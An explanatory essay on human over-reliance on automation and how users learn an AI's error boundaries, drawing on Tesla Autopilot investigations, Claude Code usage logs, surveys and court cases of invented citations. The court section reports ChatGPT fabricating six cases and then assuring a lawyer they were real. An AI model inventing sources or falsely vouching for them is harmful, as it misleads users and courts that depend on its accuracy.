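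Drivers have less time to notice that an update has changed how their car behaves. Mohanty and colleagues describe a Tesla driver whose car swerved towards a highway median at high speed after a September 2023 update to its driver-assistance software. The driver intervened in time, and several others reported similar problems. In October 2021, Tesla temporarily went back to an earlier version after a new one produced false collision warnings. We can't tell from these individual cases whether updates make driving safer on average, but average safety is not enough to judge an update by. A driver who has learned that the software handles a certain stretch of motorway watches it less closely there, as people do with any automation that rarely fails, so she is least ready for an error that an update introduces on that stretch.

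### Fixed versions, notices and relearning

Developers who build products on a language model can usually choose a fixed version. In 2023, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, OpenAI kept each one available for only a few months. The choice has since widened, and in 2026 Yu and colleagues could still run Gemini models from 2.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash side by side. Vendors also announce when they will retire models. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised at least 60 days' notice for its public models. People who use a chatbot through its website or app generally have less control over which version they get.

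Staying on a fixed version postpones the relearning without making it easier. It can also tempt people to return to an older model, because vendors often cut the price of older models. In the grading experiment, going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would turn 21.8% of all grades from right to wrong. That is more than half of the grades Llama 3.1 got right, and over three times as many as the upgrade turned from right to wrong.

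There is little evidence that update notices help users relearn where an AI fails. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a paper about showing people how an AI agent's behaviour has changed, cites one study in which users kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and another in which just telling people about an update helped restore trust after a failure. Restoring trust is useful only if the new version is reliable enough to justify it, and it doesn't help users learn which cases to check.

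Mohanty and colleagues came closer to a test by asking ten regular users of a photo-identification website to keep diaries for two weeks. The users knew they could switch between the old model and a new one, but nobody told them how the two differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Their explanations conflicted. One user thought the new model matched eyes and ears better, while another thought the old one used more of the face. One thought the old model was slower, although the two took equally long. The study did not check whether the users' choices were right, but people with such different theories cannot all have found the same boundary.

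A useful notice would tell users where the new errors are. The doctor's developers could run both classifiers on past records, list the patients whom only the old one classified correctly, and see that they were all elderly. They could then tell her what to do in one sentence, and the experiments on warnings and lessons suggest that this sometimes works. Bansal and colleagues doubt that it often will, because developers may update too frequently for experts to keep retraining, a new version can change a great many cases at once, and the changes may have no description that a person could understand. The flips that Sheng and Lu found in programming problems seem to have no such description.

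Running the two versions together for a while would let users find the new errors without a description of them. In the doctor's case, the old classifier is wrong on 50 patients in 1,000 and the new one is wrong on 20 others. Because there are only two possible answers, the classifiers disagree on exactly those 70. If she checks the charts on which they disagree, she will examine every patient the new classifier gets wrong and see that they are all elderly. Errors that both versions make would stay hidden, but she has already had a year to learn those.

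## Logs, incident reports and surveys from deployed systems

Cars provide the longest record of ordinary people relying on automation whose limits they have to learn. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a chosen speed and slows down for the car in front, went on sale in the 1990s, and newer systems also steer. Drivers usually find the limits listed in the manual, often long before they encounter one on the road.

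### Limits that drivers forget

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of an adaptive cruise control system. One listed every way the system could fail, one mentioned no failures, and one was wrong. The participants then drove with the system in a simulator three times over six weeks. Their beliefs became more accurate, but they tended to forget limits that they had read about and never encountered.

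*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on automation in cars, found that drivers who had read an idealised description of the system trusted it more at first, then steadily lost trust as they ran into limits the description had left out. The thesis concludes that trial and error is not enough without accompanying information.

Users make a mistake when they forget a system's limit because it never came up. Suppose a driver knows that her adaptive cruise control (ACC) does not brake for a car standing still in its lane, and she goes a year without coming up behind one. She has learned nothing new about that weakness, so she should still expect the system not to brake for a stationary car. The thousands of uneventful miles do give her good reason to trust it with everything else.

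In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments in which 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. The car ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented 21 of 76 drivers (28%) from hitting the object while looking at it.

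The researchers, who all worked at Volvo Cars, attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations. In their account, the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. An eye-tracking camera would count these drivers as attentive.

I would put less weight on the 28% than on the fact that such crashes happened at all. The figure counts the car and the bag together, and some drivers may have decided that a bag was not worth swerving for. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, people made their first relevant manoeuvre later with hands-off assistance than when they drove themselves. (At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises.) Part of the delay on the test track may therefore be unrelated to what drivers believed the car would do.

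Half an hour is also little time to get used to a system. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) points out that many ACC studies recruited people who had never used the system, so those studies don't show how owners behave after years of use. The main evidence on long-term use comes from crashes.

### Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control (ACC) with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and required the driver to watch the road throughout. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the NHTSA report that closed investigation EA22002, excludes about half of them for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault.

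That left 467 crashes. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet surface, and left the road. In the other 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident and the car drifted off the road. NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

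The frontal crashes are the closest match to the test track. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible for 109 of them. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and at least ten seconds in 19. Among 135 incidents with records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met the criteria Tesla then used to check driver engagement.

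A driver who brakes too late may be watching the road and expecting the car to stop, as drivers on the test track did, or she may be reading a message or asleep. The investigators inferred drivers' expectations from the circumstances of the crashes and the design of the car, including the name Autopilot, which NHTSA thought might lead people to overestimate what the system could do. Competitors used words like "assist". Autopilot also resisted when the driver tried to steer and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems the investigators tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves.

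Crash files also exaggerate how common inattention is. Suppose cars on Autopilot meet 10,000 hazards they cannot handle. In 200 cases (2%) the driver is not watching, and all of these drivers crash. In the other 9,800 the driver is watching, and 49 (0.5%) crash anyway. About four out of five crashes then involve a driver who was not watching, although 98% of all the drivers were watching. Nobody files a report when a driver sees a parked fire engine and brakes in time, so these files cannot show how many drivers know the system's limits and act on them.

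The crashes on slippery roads involve a very simple error boundary. One short sentence can describe it, and drivers can see whether the road is wet. Tesla's recommendations excluded such conditions, but people used Autopilot in them anyway. Some may have forgotten the advice, and others may have decided it was too cautious after using Autopilot in the rain many times without trouble.

In the 111 accidental cases, the driver made a more basic mistake and thought the car was still steering. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the driver overriding Autosteer. Interviews with owners suggest that the check on drivers' attention contributes to this confusion. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one owner said it was very hard not to switch Autopilot off by accident while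 trying to show that there were hands on the wheel.

Nobody knows how often cars on Autopilot crash. Tesla learns of crashes mostly when an airbag or a similar device goes off, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that police report in the United States. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers' claims, so the systems can't be ranked by counting reports.

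### After the recall

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and changed the driver warnings through a software update. NHTSA closed EA22002 the following April and opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. Fortune (2024) reported in May that investigators could find no difference between the warnings before and after the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 98.8% of the cars were remedied, but that figure measures installations, not drivers' attention.

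*Tesla dodges 30-day suspension in California after removing Autopilot* reports that Tesla discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada in January 2026, and that California's motor vehicle department had objected to the name as misleading. The regulator has turned its attention to Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but still needs an attentive driver.

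In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation into how Tesla's FSD performs when glare, dust or other conditions impair its cameras. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later version of the warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

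Drivers can see glare, so in principle they could learn to take over whenever the sun is low. A warning system makes this less likely if drivers come to take the absence of a warning as a sign that the cameras are working. An unreliable warning can therefore be worse than a simple rule about when to take over, especially if it works often enough for people to depend on it.

*House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a member of Congress asked the government to act on 43 videos, found by NBC News, of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos were from that year. They show that some people trust the car far too much, but not whether this is becoming more common, because the number of videos also depends on how many cars have the software and how many passers-by are filming.

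Drivers also over-rely on systems other than Tesla's. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that over-reliance contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024 in which Fords driving hands-free hit stationary vehicles (NTSB, 2026). In the Philadelphia crash, the driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone, and the NTSB attributed the distraction to over-reliance on the system. It is hard to see how an investigator could tell whether a driver looked at her phone because she trusted the car or would have looked at it anyway. *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* (Funk, 2026) reports that the board's chair went further, saying that hands-free systems do not improve safety because people depend on them too much. Establishing that would take crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads with and without the system, which two crashes cannot provide.

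Outsiders who want to do better lack some of the data they need. US rules require manufacturers to report crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, matched one of Tesla's reports to a fatal crash in Missouri in April 2025 that local news had covered as an ordinary accident. Tesla had blacked out the description of the crash and the field on whether the car was inside the conditions the system was designed for. Researchers would need that field to tell whether the driver had taken the system past its limits.

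### Coding agents

The company that runs an AI agent can record every session, including those in which nothing goes wrong. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used such records to study people working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before it changes files or runs commands, but users can let it approve its own actions.

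New users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction. Anthropic interprets these patterns as users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

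That may be right, and it would be good news, since someone who had learned the error boundary would behave this way. But automatic approval itself causes part of the rise in interruptions. A user who must approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission. Once she turns on automatic approval, she can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so the interruption rate could rise even if she were paying less attention.

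The bigger difficulty is that the logs record when people interrupted but not when they should have. The table describes three invented users over 100 turns each, all with automatic approval turned on.

| User | Turns with a mistake | Turns interrupted | Mistakes interrupted | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows where the agent fails | 10 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Interrupts mainly because the agent is slow | 10 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
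| Has moved on to harder work | 30 | 9 | 8 | 22 |

All three would look the same in a count of approvals and interruptions, and Anthropic's own breakdown of reasons includes slowness as well as corrections. Experienced users also differ from new ones for reasons other than learning. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session, and those who stayed may have had simpler work or already been more skilled.

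To tell whether users are targeting their checks better or becoming less vigilant, researchers would have to know what happened in the turns that nobody interrupted. They could have independent reviewers examine a random sample of those turns, or count how often users later undid or repaired the work. They should also follow the same people over time on similar tasks, with the same version of the agent, because a better agent needs fewer corrections however closely users check it.

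Researchers could test this more precisely by planting mistakes, some of a kind the agent often makes and some of a kind it rarely makes. If experience teaches users where to look for mistakes, experienced users should catch more of the common ones than new users do, though perhaps fewer of the rare ones. If they have simply stopped checking, they should catch fewer of both. Users would have to agree to this beforehand, and the mistakes would have to be harmless, which rules out many of the most interesting cases.

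### What people say they check

People can at least give their reasons in a survey. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people. Those who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking about it, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. People said they took more care when a mistake would matter, and less when a task seemed trivial or time was short.

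Checking according to the stakes is half of the threshold rule, which also accounts for the chance that the answer is wrong. A person who considers only the stakes will check an important answer even if the AI almost never gets such answers wrong, and will accept many minor answers unchecked even if the AI often gets them wrong. The respondents' confidence in the AI was their estimate of the chance of error, and the survey did not test whether that estimate was accurate.

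People also leave work unchecked when they doubt it. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers that the software company Sonar published in January 2026, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in reporting such a gap. Developers can also reasonably skip the check on a throwaway script, so the gap is not necessarily a failing. The survey would be more useful if it had asked which code people left unchecked.

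People's answers about their own checking are also less reliable than they look. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and there is no obvious reason to expect people to remember more accurately how carefully they read something.

### Invented cases in court

Chatbots may cite court decisions that do not exist, a weakness that is easy to describe to lawyers and unusually easy for them to check. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline, that cited six cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. He had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were.

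News outlets around the world covered the story, and in 2024 the American Bar Association told lawyers that they had to verify what these tools produce. The errors continued, and in February 2025 a judge in Wyoming fined three lawyers over a filing against Walmart in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. The lawyer who drafted it had used his firm's own AI platform, and the other two had signed without checking the citations.

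A few months later, two law firms in a California insurance dispute had to pay about $31,000 over a brief in which about nine of the 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. A lawyer at one firm had used AI to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at the other, who did not know it came from AI, so whatever they understood about chatbots could not help them. The retired judge handling the matter discovered the problem only because he found the cases persuasive and went to read them.

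Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of such cases worldwide, had recorded about 500 by early November 2025. He said new cases had risen that year from about two a week to two or three a day.

We can't tell from the count whether lawyers learned anything from the publicity, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. Suppose 10,000 filings a month involve AI and 1% of them contain an invented case. That makes 100 bad filings. If use then grows to 100,000 filings and the share falls to 0.3%, there will be 300, even though people have become more careful. The database also includes many people who represented themselves and may never have heard of the New York case.

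The record does establish that publicity and fines have not been enough to stop a well-known error that anyone can catch by looking up a case. It probably misses many failures, since an invented citation enters the database only if an opponent or a judge notices it and the court then mentions it in a decision. It also misses the successes, because no public record is made when a lawyer checks every case and deletes an invented one before filing.
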